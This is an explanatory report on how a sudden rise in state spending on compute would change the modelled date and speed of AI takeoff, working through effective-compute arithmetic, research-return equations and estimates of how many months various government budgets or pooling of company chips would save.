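# How much a sudden rise in state spending changes the modelled date and speed of AI takeoff

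## What do takeoff models measure, and where does spending enter them?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of people's mental work to doing all of it. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this period. Several start from the method in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to train a system that matches human abilities, and then when somebody could afford that much. Later modellers added a feedback loop, in which AI systems that help with AI research speed up the development of their successors. This is already happening to some degree. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's measurements of how much of the company's research and development its AI systems did by themselves,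 with people supervising only at a high level. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Computation ("compute") costs money, so a government that suddenly spent far more on it would change one of the main inputs to these models.

### Date and speed

A takeoff date is the date on which a stated milestone occurs in a takeoff model. A common milestone is full automation of AI research, when AI systems do all of that work and human researchers no longer add to it. Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to get from a stated partial level of automation to a stated full level.

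Those two levels differ from model to model, and a speed means little without them. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary adjustments within a year. Davidson concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might get AI to 5%, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, measures the time from a system that can replace a project's entire coding staff to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both measure what AI could do. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds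 report* distinguishes this from AI's impact on the world, which regulation or safety worries could stretch over decades.

The same change in a model's assumptions can make full automation arrive earlier and takeoff slower. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do 20% of tasks needs a training run of 10^32 FLOP, and AI able to do all of them needs 10^36. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and these figures assume the algorithms of 2020.) The distance between the two figures, here four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, is the effective compute gap. If the 20% level needed only 10^30 and the 100% level still needed 10^36, AI would start doing a useful part of research earlier, which would speed up progress and bring full automation sooner. But takeoff from 20% to 100% would take longer, because AI would have six orders of magnitude to cross instead of four.

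### Effective compute and its logarithm

Money enters through a product:

effective compute = dollars spent on compute × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of useful training that developers get from each unit of physical compute. Doubling it has the same effect in the model as doubling the number of chips.

Effective compute is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by algorithmic efficiency. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* quotes a now-dated rental price of $1 an hour for a chip that performs about 10^14 operations a second, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP and a billion dollars buys 3.6 × 10^26. With algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020, that is 3.6 × 10^27 of effective compute. A tenfold increase in the budget would raise this to 3.6 × 10^28, as would chips ten times cheaper or a further tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

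Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, the billion-dollar run above is, in powers of ten, 9 (the dollars) plus about 17.6 (the compute per dollar) plus 1 (the algorithms), or about 27.6. A tenfold rise in any of the three adds 1. Growth rates add in the same way, so the time needed to cross a gap is the size of the gap divided by the combined growth rate. In a simplified version of Davidson's calculation, which leaves out any help from AI itself, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders takes about eight years. With AI's help included, his best guess is about five years.

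Under the assumption of logarithmic returns, each tenfold rise in effective compute adds about the same amount of capability. Raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion then improves capability about as much as raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion, though the second increase costs ten times as much. A very large sum can therefore have a modest effect, and the time it saves depends on how fast effective compute would have grown without it.

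One version of the assumption is in Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In its model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Going from 50% of tasks to 73% takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Multiplying by the same factor again brings the share to 88%, and a third time to 95%. Equal multiples therefore give roughly equal gains in the middle of the curve and smaller ones near the top. The width of the range matters more than the shape of the curve, because a tenfold rise in effective compute from the 50% point would take the share past 73% at the low end of the range but leave it short of 73% at the high end.

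Some people reject the premise. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's account of Davidson's report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks somebody may find a new kind of AI that works far better than deep learning, and that arguments from compute would then stop mattering. Davidson puts the probability of a substantial discontinuity around the human range at about 6%.

### How research turns into better algorithms

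Dollars and chip prices account for two of the factors in effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency grows through research, and most of the models describe that growth with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in general:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency. E is research input, meaning the researchers (human or AI) and, in some versions, the compute they use. The constant c sets the units.

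The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more of it goes on at once. Twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. At λ = 0.5, ten times the input gives about 3.2 times the speed.

The exponent β describes how ideas get harder to find. Each idea can be found only once, and researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of one-time gains in AI: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. If β is 0.5 and A has risen fourfold, the same research input produces half the growth rate it did before.

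The ratio r = λ/β combines the two effects. When research input E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles where λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A, so A grows r times as fast as E. Equivalently, each doubling of cumulative research input doubles algorithmic efficiency r times. Davidson used about 1.25 in 2023, based on an estimate of past spending that he called shaky. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with 90% intervals that together run from about 0.4 to 3.2. After full automation, better algorithms mean more or better AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Such acceleration, with AI improving algorithms and no growth in compute, is a software intelligence explosion.

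λ also matters on its own for a sudden change in spending, because multiplying research input by k immediately multiplies the speed of research by k^λ. The sources disagree widely on its value. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, has a default λ of 0.4, and Kwa's equivalent lies between 0.8 and 1. The average of the estimates in Chan and colleagues is 1.40, which is above the limit of 1 in Jones's equation and would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. A tenfold rise in input would therefore initially multiply the speed of research by about 2.5 for GATE, 6 to 10 for Kwa, and 25 for the average in Chan and colleagues. None of these sources makes this comparison, which is rough because GATE counts dollars, Kwa counts staff and compute together, and the 1.40 rests on counts of published researchers. Still, most of this disagreement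 does not show up in estimates of r, because a high λ usually comes with a high β.

### Where the money can go

A government can put its money into larger training runs, into compute for experiments, or into research staff.

Larger training runs directly increase effective compute. Ten times the money buys ten times the compute if enough chips are available at the same price. In the short run they may not be, and then the largest run can grow only by using a larger share of the world's existing chips. How much more it could grow this way is its room for scale-up.

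Experiment compute is the compute that researchers use to test ideas before a full training run. It raises E, so its effect passes through λ and arrives gradually, as better algorithms. Staff raise E too. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two in a function with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one can replace the other. If it is low, adding only researchers or only compute achieves little. In Kwa's model, at the middle of his ranges, doubling research compute multiplies research output by about 1.6, while doubling human staff multiplies it by about 1.16. His model also uses a single compute series for both effective compute and research input, so a rise in compute acts through both channels.

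As AI systems take over more research, a government that buys compute is increasingly also buying research labour. Tadepalli separates training and experiment compute from inference compute, which runs finished AI systems. His model covers only inference compute, which it treats as the labour supply of automated researchers. Ord writes AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency.

### A jump, a faster trend and a decision by the state

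A spending jump suddenly multiplies spending by some factor k, after which spending grows at its old rate. A rise in the growth rate has a small effect at first, but the effect compounds. For example, if spending doubles every year, a tenfold jump keeps it at ten times its old path. If spending instead began to triple every year, it would overtake the path with the jump in a little under six years and continue to pull away.

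If research input is set outside the model, a one-time jump by a factor of k immediately multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by k^λ. As A rises, further gains get harder at a rate set by β, and growth returns to its old rate. In the long run A is k^r times as high as it would have been, or about 18 times for a tenfold jump at r = 1.25. Only a lasting rise in the growth rate of research input makes A grow faster permanently, and that effect takes time to appear. In Davidson's example of chip research, progress depends on cumulative spending. If growth in annual spending rose from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to start growing faster than 10%.

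A jump in spending is state-driven when a government decides on it for strategic reasons, such as military advantage or fear of a rival, and would do so whether or not the investment was profitable. Company spending mostly follows expected profit, so it tends to rise as AI becomes useful, but a state can raise its spending earlier or later than that. Davidson's nearest equivalent to a state-driven jump is wake-up, the point in a model when governments and companies grasp AI's value and investment starts to grow faster. Some of his growth rates after wake-up draw on state-driven episodes, including the wartime expansion of munitions production and American defence and space research after the Second World War. He lists as a limitation that his work does not account for investors' incentives.

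The main models differ in whether spending is a fixed input, a rule or a choice:

- Kwa's model for METR takes compute and human staff as fixed series, with compute growing 2.6 times a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. It gives a date for 99% automation of AI research and, by design, no takeoff speed.
- The AI Futures Project's model also takes its supply of compute from outside, and gives both the date of full coding automation and the time from there to superintelligence.
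- Davidson's Full Takeoff Model has a rule: spending grows faster once AI can automate a set share of tasks. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it is an economic growth model with separate equations for ordinary production, chip research and software research.
- In *GATE* spending is a choice. Epoch AI's researchers solve for the path of investment that leaves consumers best off over time.
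- The models of a software intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues and in Tadepalli hold compute constant, so new spending enters them only as a change in the starting point.

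## How much time does a one-time jump in compute save?

The growth rates of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency are enough to estimate how much sooner a jump in compute brings a milestone. No published source gives the savings in this form, so the figures in years are original calculations from published rates, except where a source is credited.

### The immediate saving

Suppose that AI reaches a milestone once the effective compute of the largest training run passes some threshold, and that effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year. The compute in that run then suddenly rises by a factor of k, after which growth carries on as before. On a logarithmic scale the line moves up by log10(k) and keeps its slope, so it crosses the threshold earlier by

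immediate saving = log10(k) / g

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, or 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. A fairly cautious figure for growth in algorithmic efficiency is 3x a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. Adding the two gives a g of about 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. A tenfold jump in compute is one order of magnitude, so it saves 1/1.18 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. A doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude and saves about three months.

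The formula's time saving is capped at the time left before the milestone. If the milestone was four months away, a tenfold jump in compute saves at most four months. The benefit also takes time to appear, because someone has to train a model on the new compute first.

With the jump, AI reaches the milestone when compute on the old path would still have been a factor of k below the threshold. The jump therefore saves the time the old path would have taken to grow by that last factor of k. If compute growth is likely to slow before the milestone, g in the formula should be the slower, later rate.

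### The maximum saving

The immediate saving is calculated as if algorithms improve at the same pace regardless of compute. But if the jump also gives researchers more compute for experiments, algorithms improve faster. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the extreme case, in which experiment compute is the only input to research. Algorithmic efficiency then eventually grows r times as fast as compute, where r is the returns to software research.

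In that model, compute is the only thing that grows by itself. When it grows 5x a year, a tenfold jump puts it where it would otherwise have been 1.43 years later. If algorithms could also leap to their level of 1.43 years later, the entire future path would move forward by that amount. They can't, so this is an upper limit:

maximum saving = log10(k) / (growth of compute alone, in orders of magnitude a year)

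For a doubling, the maximum is about five months.

The maximum time saved does not depend on r. In the long run, a jump multiplies effective compute by k^(1+r), because algorithms gain a factor of k^r on top of the factor of k from compute. But effective compute also grows 1 + r times as fast as compute, so the two effects cancel.

The same limit applies if AI systems do some of the research, because their labour also runs on compute. The saving is smaller if progress also depends on things that grow on their own schedule, such as human staff, because a jump in compute does not make them grow sooner. Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version with human researchers, using estimates for OpenAI in which compute has about a third of the weight in research, r is about 0.95 and staff numbers grow 1.6x a year. On these figures, a tenfold jump in compute with no extra staff eventually saves about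 1.25 years instead of 1.43.

### How fast algorithms catch up

On the day of the jump, a project has the chips of 1.43 years later and the algorithms of today. Its researchers still have to find the missing ideas, and ten times the experiment compute does not make them ten times as fast. For a jump at time zero, Jones's equation has an exact solution:

A with the jump / A without it = [k^λ − (k^λ − 1) × e^(−λnt)]^(1/β)

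Here n is the growth rate of compute in natural-log units (1.61 for 5x a year) and t is the number of years since the jump. At t = 0 the ratio is 1, and only the immediate saving applies. As t grows, the ratio approaches k^r and the saving approaches its maximum.

The catch-up runs at a rate of λ × n. With compute growing 5x a year, the remaining shortfall halves about every five months if λ is 1 and every ten months if λ is 0.5. Whitfill and colleagues also put the half-life "on the order of months", so they leave the transition out of their forecasts. The transition matters more for a sudden jump, because AI may reach the milestone before the catch-up is complete. At λ = 0.5, a tenfold jump saves about 1.1 years if AI reaches the milestone six months after the jump, 1.25 years if it takes one year, and 1.36 years if it takes two.

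### Are 5x and 3x the right rates?

The estimate that training compute has grown 5x a year is fairly secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same number. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have risen 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x a year, which together imply 5.2x annual growth in compute.

It is less reliable as a forecast. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Leading companies have expanded faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. That cannot continue indefinitely, and Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth could depend much more directly on total chip production.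 2.5x a year is therefore a reasonable slow case.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more:

- Tadepalli pools four sources into about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x. His main source measures the fall in the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score, where the others measure the compute needed to train one.
- Whitfill and colleagues derive 3.5x, with a 95% interval of about 2x to 37x, from the growth in METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes half the time.
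- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get 6x, with a range of 1x to 50x.
- A review in Epoch AI's newsletter ends with a best guess of 10x and an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It allows for post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial run, which the published estimates mostly fail to capture.

So 3x is towards the low end, though the evidence is poor. The newsletter review attributes this to small datasets and doubtful statistical assumptions, and mentions a criticism that one well-known estimate could be as much as nine times too fast. One recent source also implies a rate well below 3x. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), training compute grows by a factor of nearly 5,000 while the algorithmic improvements that developers share add a factor of 7.5, which is less than a quarter as much on a logarithmic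 scale. If the same ratio held while compute grew 5x a year, shared improvements would add only about 1.5x a year. That excludes techniques specific to one developer, which produce differences in efficiency of up to 61x.

Faster algorithmic progress makes the immediate saving smaller, because the old path would have reached the threshold sooner. With compute growing 5x a year, a tenfold jump immediately saves a year if algorithms improve 2x a year, seven months if they improve 10x, and five months if they improve 50x. The maximum saving stays at 1.43 years, so at the faster rates most of it comes from the jump's effect on research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the combined rate in the 2x case, 10x a year, and describes it as conservative.

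### The savings for different jumps

In the table, normal compute growth is 5x a year in the fast case and 2.5x in the slow case. The immediate savings are based on algorithms improving 3x a year in both cases. The largest k a government could buy depends on how much companies already spend and how many chips exist.

| Jump (k) | Immediate saving, compute growing 5x a year | Maximum saving, 5x a year | Immediate saving, compute growing 2.5x a year | Maximum saving, 2.5x a year |
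|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 years | 0.43 years | 0.34 years | 0.76 years |
| 3 | 0.41 years | 0.68 years | 0.55 years | 1.20 years |
| 10 | 0.85 years | 1.43 years | 1.14 years | 2.51 years |
| 100 | 1.70 years | 2.86 years | 2.29 years | 5.03 years |

A jump of a given size saves more time when normal growth is slow, because the same increase would otherwise have taken longer. When compute grows 5x a year, it increases tenfold within a year and a half without government help. When it grows 2.5x a year, the same increase takes two and a half years. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example with even slower growth, in which spending grows continuously at 30% a year, compute per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. At those rates, a tenfold jump would save 2.1 years immediately, and at most 3.3 years.

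Algorithms also catch up more slowly when compute grows more slowly. At 2.5x a year and λ = 0.5, the shortfall takes about 18 months to halve, so the larger maximum in the slow columns matters mainly for milestones several years away.

OpenAI projects that growth in its spending on compute will slow from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues compared forecasts based on those projections with a continuation of the trend. With the slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% reliability milestone is delayed by seven years. The time saved by a jump in compute depends on the growth rate shortly before a milestone is reached, so if growth slows as projected, a jump made today would save more time on those milestones than today's 5x growth rate suggests.

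### A jump compared with a faster trend

Once algorithms have caught up, a one-time jump in compute saves the same amount of time however distant the milestone is, whereas a lasting rise in the growth rate saves more time for more distant milestones.

Suppose a government permanently raises the growth of compute from 5x to 10x a year, while algorithms continue to improve 3x a year. Effective compute then grows by 1.48 orders of magnitude a year instead of 1.18. For a milestone four orders of magnitude away, the faster growth saves about 0.7 years, compared with 0.85 years from a one-time tenfold jump in compute. For a milestone eight orders away, the faster growth saves 1.4 years, while the jump still saves 0.85. The two policies save the same amount of time when the milestone is about five orders of magnitude away.

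After 3.3 years the faster trend already needs as much extra compute as the jump provided, and the multiple continues to double every year.

If research depends on compute, the faster trend saves more time than this, because it also speeds up algorithmic progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves time-horizon growth. With human researchers included, the reduction is still about 45%.

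### Do returns follow the logarithm?

Neither formula relies on logarithmic returns, because both calculate when effective compute will pass a threshold, and the shape of the curve between compute and capability does not affect that. Logarithmic returns do affect how much AI improves on the day of the jump and how far away the next milestone is.

The most direct evidence comes from families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Ho and colleagues used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, then compared scores with training compute within three families of four Llama models from Meta. Scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. On average across the families, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65).

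That slope provides a check on the immediate saving without an estimate of algorithmic progress. The best available models improved by 0.55 points a year, so 0.39 points equals about 0.7 years of progress. The slopes for the individual Llama families give a range of 0.5 to 0.85 years.

Whitfill and colleagues ran a similar test on time horizons, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8, or one and a half doublings. That equals about ten and a half months of progress at the 2019 to 2025 rate of one doubling every seven months, and six and a half months at the faster rate since 2023 of one every 131 days. Both checks are close to the formula's ten months or somewhat below it, as expected if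 algorithms have been improving faster than 3x a year.

Trends over time are weaker evidence about the returns to compute. Epoch AI's capability index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while compute grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern. But the index rose by only 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, and the long-run growth rate of training compute did not double when reasoning models arrived. A change in method more than doubled the index's yearly gain.

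#### Flattening and thresholds

Some evidence suggests that returns grow more slowly than logarithmically at large scale. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, the line levels off at the top. Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, so the larger models had too little data for their size. Correcting for this straightened the line, but a curve that bends downwards still fitted slightly better. Whitfill and colleagues consider two model families too few to settle the question.

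If returns flatten, every milestone needs more effective compute and is further away. If compute grows at a constant rate, a jump still saves the same number of years, but that saving is a smaller share of a longer wait. If compute growth slows, flattening increases the saving because it pushes milestones further into the slow period. Whitfill and colleagues find that the compute slowdown delays AI that can do week-long tasks by seven years with the downward-bending curve, compared with two years under a straight line. A jump would therefore recover more time with the bending curve.

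An ability might instead appear abruptly once effective compute passes some level. A jump that falls short of that level would then produce little visible improvement, while a slightly larger one would produce the whole improvement at once. In both cases the date comes earlier by the amount in the formulas, so a government that judged its spending by the first model it trained could easily misjudge the effect.

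#### When compute and algorithms do not simply multiply

More seriously, effective compute may not be a simple product. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in its experiments that better algorithms help more at larger scale. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the measured efficiency gains on a logarithmic scale. However, according to the newsletter review, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about modern models extrapolate another five orders of magnitude.

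If the finding holds, a jump in compute saves more time than its immediate effect suggests, because it also unlocks gains from algorithms that need larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example where better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them. With compute fixed, capability eventually stalls at the square of compute. If compute then jumps by a factor of k, capability rises by a factor of k², provided the existing algorithms are good enough to use all the new compute. Capability would also have grown with the square of compute under normal growth, so the jump delivers the maximum saving immediately.

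The same paper suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because compute was growing. If so, the dependence on scale is partly a choice, and researchers with a fixed supply of compute would find other ways to make progress.

The saving would be smaller if progress depends on better training data. The newsletter review attributes much of what looks like algorithmic progress to such data, and notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Developers buy much of that data from specialist firms, and extra chips do not supply it. To the extent that progress comes from better data, algorithms would not fully catch up after a jump in compute, and the saving would stay closer to the immediate figure than to the maximum.

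## How large a jump could government money buy on top of what companies already spend?

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, published by Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a national AI project in the United States could complete. They assumed the government would pool private companies' AI chips and spend the same share of GDP on compute as the country spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme in their peak years. That share was 0.4% for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for Apollo, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy. They concluded that the project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

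### Where the two years come from

Berg and Ho work out the size of the run in two ways, one of which starts from the budget. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. A dollar of hardware buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second in the first year and 30% more each year after that. The project uses all its chips for a single 100-day run, at 40% of their theoretical speed and in a low-precision number format that doubles that speed. This gives 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

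The other calculation includes no government money. Companies in the US already had about $99 billion worth of AI hardware, and if Nvidia's sales continued on trend, they would buy about $230 billion more each year. Together that equals about 27 million H100s, the Nvidia chip Epoch AI uses as its unit, and a 100-day run on all of them would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho say their budget is in line with the existing trend.

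So the project's advantage comes from pooling chips that companies would have bought anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which is worth about a year. They do not explain the other year in detail, but most of it probably comes from their assumption that the project uses every chip for one run, while companies divide theirs between training, experiments and customers.

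Epoch AI's more recent figures shorten the government project's lead over companies. Berg and Ho compared their run with a trend of 4x growth a year, while Epoch AI now gives 5x and lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the 5x trend continues from Grok 4's release in July 2025, companies would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in about spring 2029, some fifteen months after the end of 2027. The three years of spending in Berg and Ho's estimate also began in 2025, so a project that started now would finish later.

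### What companies spend now

Private investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. That is more than the combined peaks of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, at 1.2%.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft account for much of this. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), their planned capital spending for 2026 totalled at least $640 billion as of January, $720 to $745 billion as of July and $720 to $740 billion as of the end of October. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for 2027. The rating agency Moody's also expects more than $1 trillion in 2027, for a group that adds Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. The research firm TrendForce counts nine cloud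 providers, four of them Chinese, and puts their total at $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

The table applies the time-saved formulas to these baselines, assuming compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. The results are this report's own calculations. Each cell gives the range of months saved, from the immediate saving to the maximum.

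| Private spending each year | Government adds $244 billion (0.8% of GDP) | Government adds $1.5 trillion (5% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| $430 billion (US computing infrastructure, early 2026 rate) | 1.6x, saves 2.0 to 3.4 months | 4.5x, saves 6.7 to 11.3 months |
| $730 billion (four companies, 2026) | 1.3x, saves 1.3 to 2.1 months | 3.1x, saves 5.0 to 8.4 months |
| $1 trillion (four companies, 2027) | 1.2x, saves 1.0 to 1.6 months | 2.5x, saves 4.1 to 6.9 months |
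| $1.5 trillion (nine providers, 2027) | 1.2x, saves 0.7 to 1.1 months | 2.0x, saves 3.1 to 5.2 months |

An Apollo-sized programme on top of the four companies' 2026 plans therefore saves one to two months. A programme six times as large saves five to eight months, but neither of Berg and Ho's examples provides a peacetime precedent for one that size.

These figures assume that chip prices stay constant, the government spends all the added money on AI compute, companies don't change their plans, the largest training run grows in proportion to total spending, and the new chips are in use immediately.

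The baselines are imperfect too. Not all of the four companies' spending goes on AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending. Counting only AI spending would make the government's share larger. But the four-company total leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. The row for US computing infrastructure is the closest to pure AI spending, but it covers a quarter well in the past.

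### Pooling what already exists

A government could get a larger jump by combining the compute of the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceX's AI lab 0.62 million. Together they had 6.1 million, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone.

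By the same formulas, a jump of 3.5x saves about six to nine months. That is slightly more than the government would save by adding $1.5 trillion a year to the four companies' 2026 spending, and it needs no new chips. But the estimates behind it are rough. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind alone runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. If a national project took over all five developers' chips and stopped serving customers, it would have about seven times OpenAI's research compute and save roughly nine to fifteen months. It would also lose the revenue that pays for much of the next round of construction.

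The state could go further and requisition companies' chips. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute. Much of that compute serves cloud customers and ordinary products such as advertising and recommendation systems, so taking it would disrupt a large part of the economy.

Money can have a similar effect if it all goes to one developer. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A further $244 billion would multiply that budget by almost six, which would save OpenAI eight to thirteen months if it could rent the extra chips at current prices. Most of those chips would have to come from other users, so OpenAI would gain much more than the industry as a whole.

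### Prices and displaced private spending

The supply of chips may not grow as fast as the budget. Suppliers would then raise their prices, and part of the new money would go to those higher prices instead of more chips. Berg and Ho leave this effect out of their estimate.

AI chips and memory are already in short supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026, and attributes this mainly to purchases by Anthropic and OpenAI. A Federal Reserve (2026) staff note describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as an increasingly binding constraint. According to Moody's, customers have already booked almost all the memory for AI systems that suppliers will make in 2027 and 2028. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new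 capacity in 2026, but Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC's customers were still asking for more.

If an extra $244 billion a year pushed prices up by a further 30%, the 1.3x rise in spending would buy only about 3% more compute.

The effect depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which suppliers increase output when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is e, multiplying spending by m multiplies the quantity of compute by m^(e/(1+e)). On a logarithmic scale, the jump shrinks to e/(1+e) of its original size, and the time it saves shrinks by the same factor. With an elasticity of 1, the saving halves, so the $1.5 trillion programme saves two and a half to four months instead of five to eight. With an elasticity of 0, total compute does not change. The government could still pool compute by outbidding other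 buyers, and its $244 billion would buy about a quarter of the new chips, at a much higher price.

A government can also displace private investment without changing the price. Companies might postpone a data centre if they expected the state to build one, or ask the state to pay for a project they had already planned. If every two dollars of public money replaced one dollar of private money, the Apollo-sized budget would save about one month.

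How much government money would add depends largely on what limits companies' spending. In late 2026 the evidence mostly points to physical supply. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI*). Epoch AI also concluded, in a case study of Anthropic, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. While supply is the limit, public money would mostly compete with private money for the same chips.

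Pressure from investors may slow private spending. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that five large technology companies spent $230 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, $32 billion more than their operations generated. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI cloud companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase it. If private investment stalled, suppliers would have spare capacity and public money would displace much less private spending. If compute growth also fell to 2.5x a year, adding the same $244 billion to $730 billion would save about two to four months.

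### Adding to a growing stock

Developers train on all the chips they have, including those they bought in earlier years. A jump in annual purchases therefore raises total compute by a smaller percentage than it raises annual spending.

If the stock of chips and annual purchases both normally grow 2.5x a year, the recent rate that Epoch AI gives for new capacity, buyers would add 150 chips over the next year for every 100 in place today. If the government raises purchases by a third, they add 200, and the stock reaches 300 instead of 250, a rise of 20%. After two years the rise is about 28%. The $1.5 trillion programme multiplies spending by 3.1, which makes the stock 2.3 times as large after one year and 2.8 times after two. The increase in the stock quickly approaches the increase in spending because recent purchases make up most of the stock.

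This calculation assumes that the government's contribution grows as fast as private spending. A fixed budget would add a smaller share each year as private spending grew. If the four companies' spending rose from $730 billion to $1 trillion in 2027 and grew at the same rate again in 2028, it would reach about $1.4 trillion, and the government's $244 billion would add less than a fifth.

### Construction and testing

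Larger sums take longer to turn into working chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year and building a data centre for them takes one to two years. A very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years. Upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, partly because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

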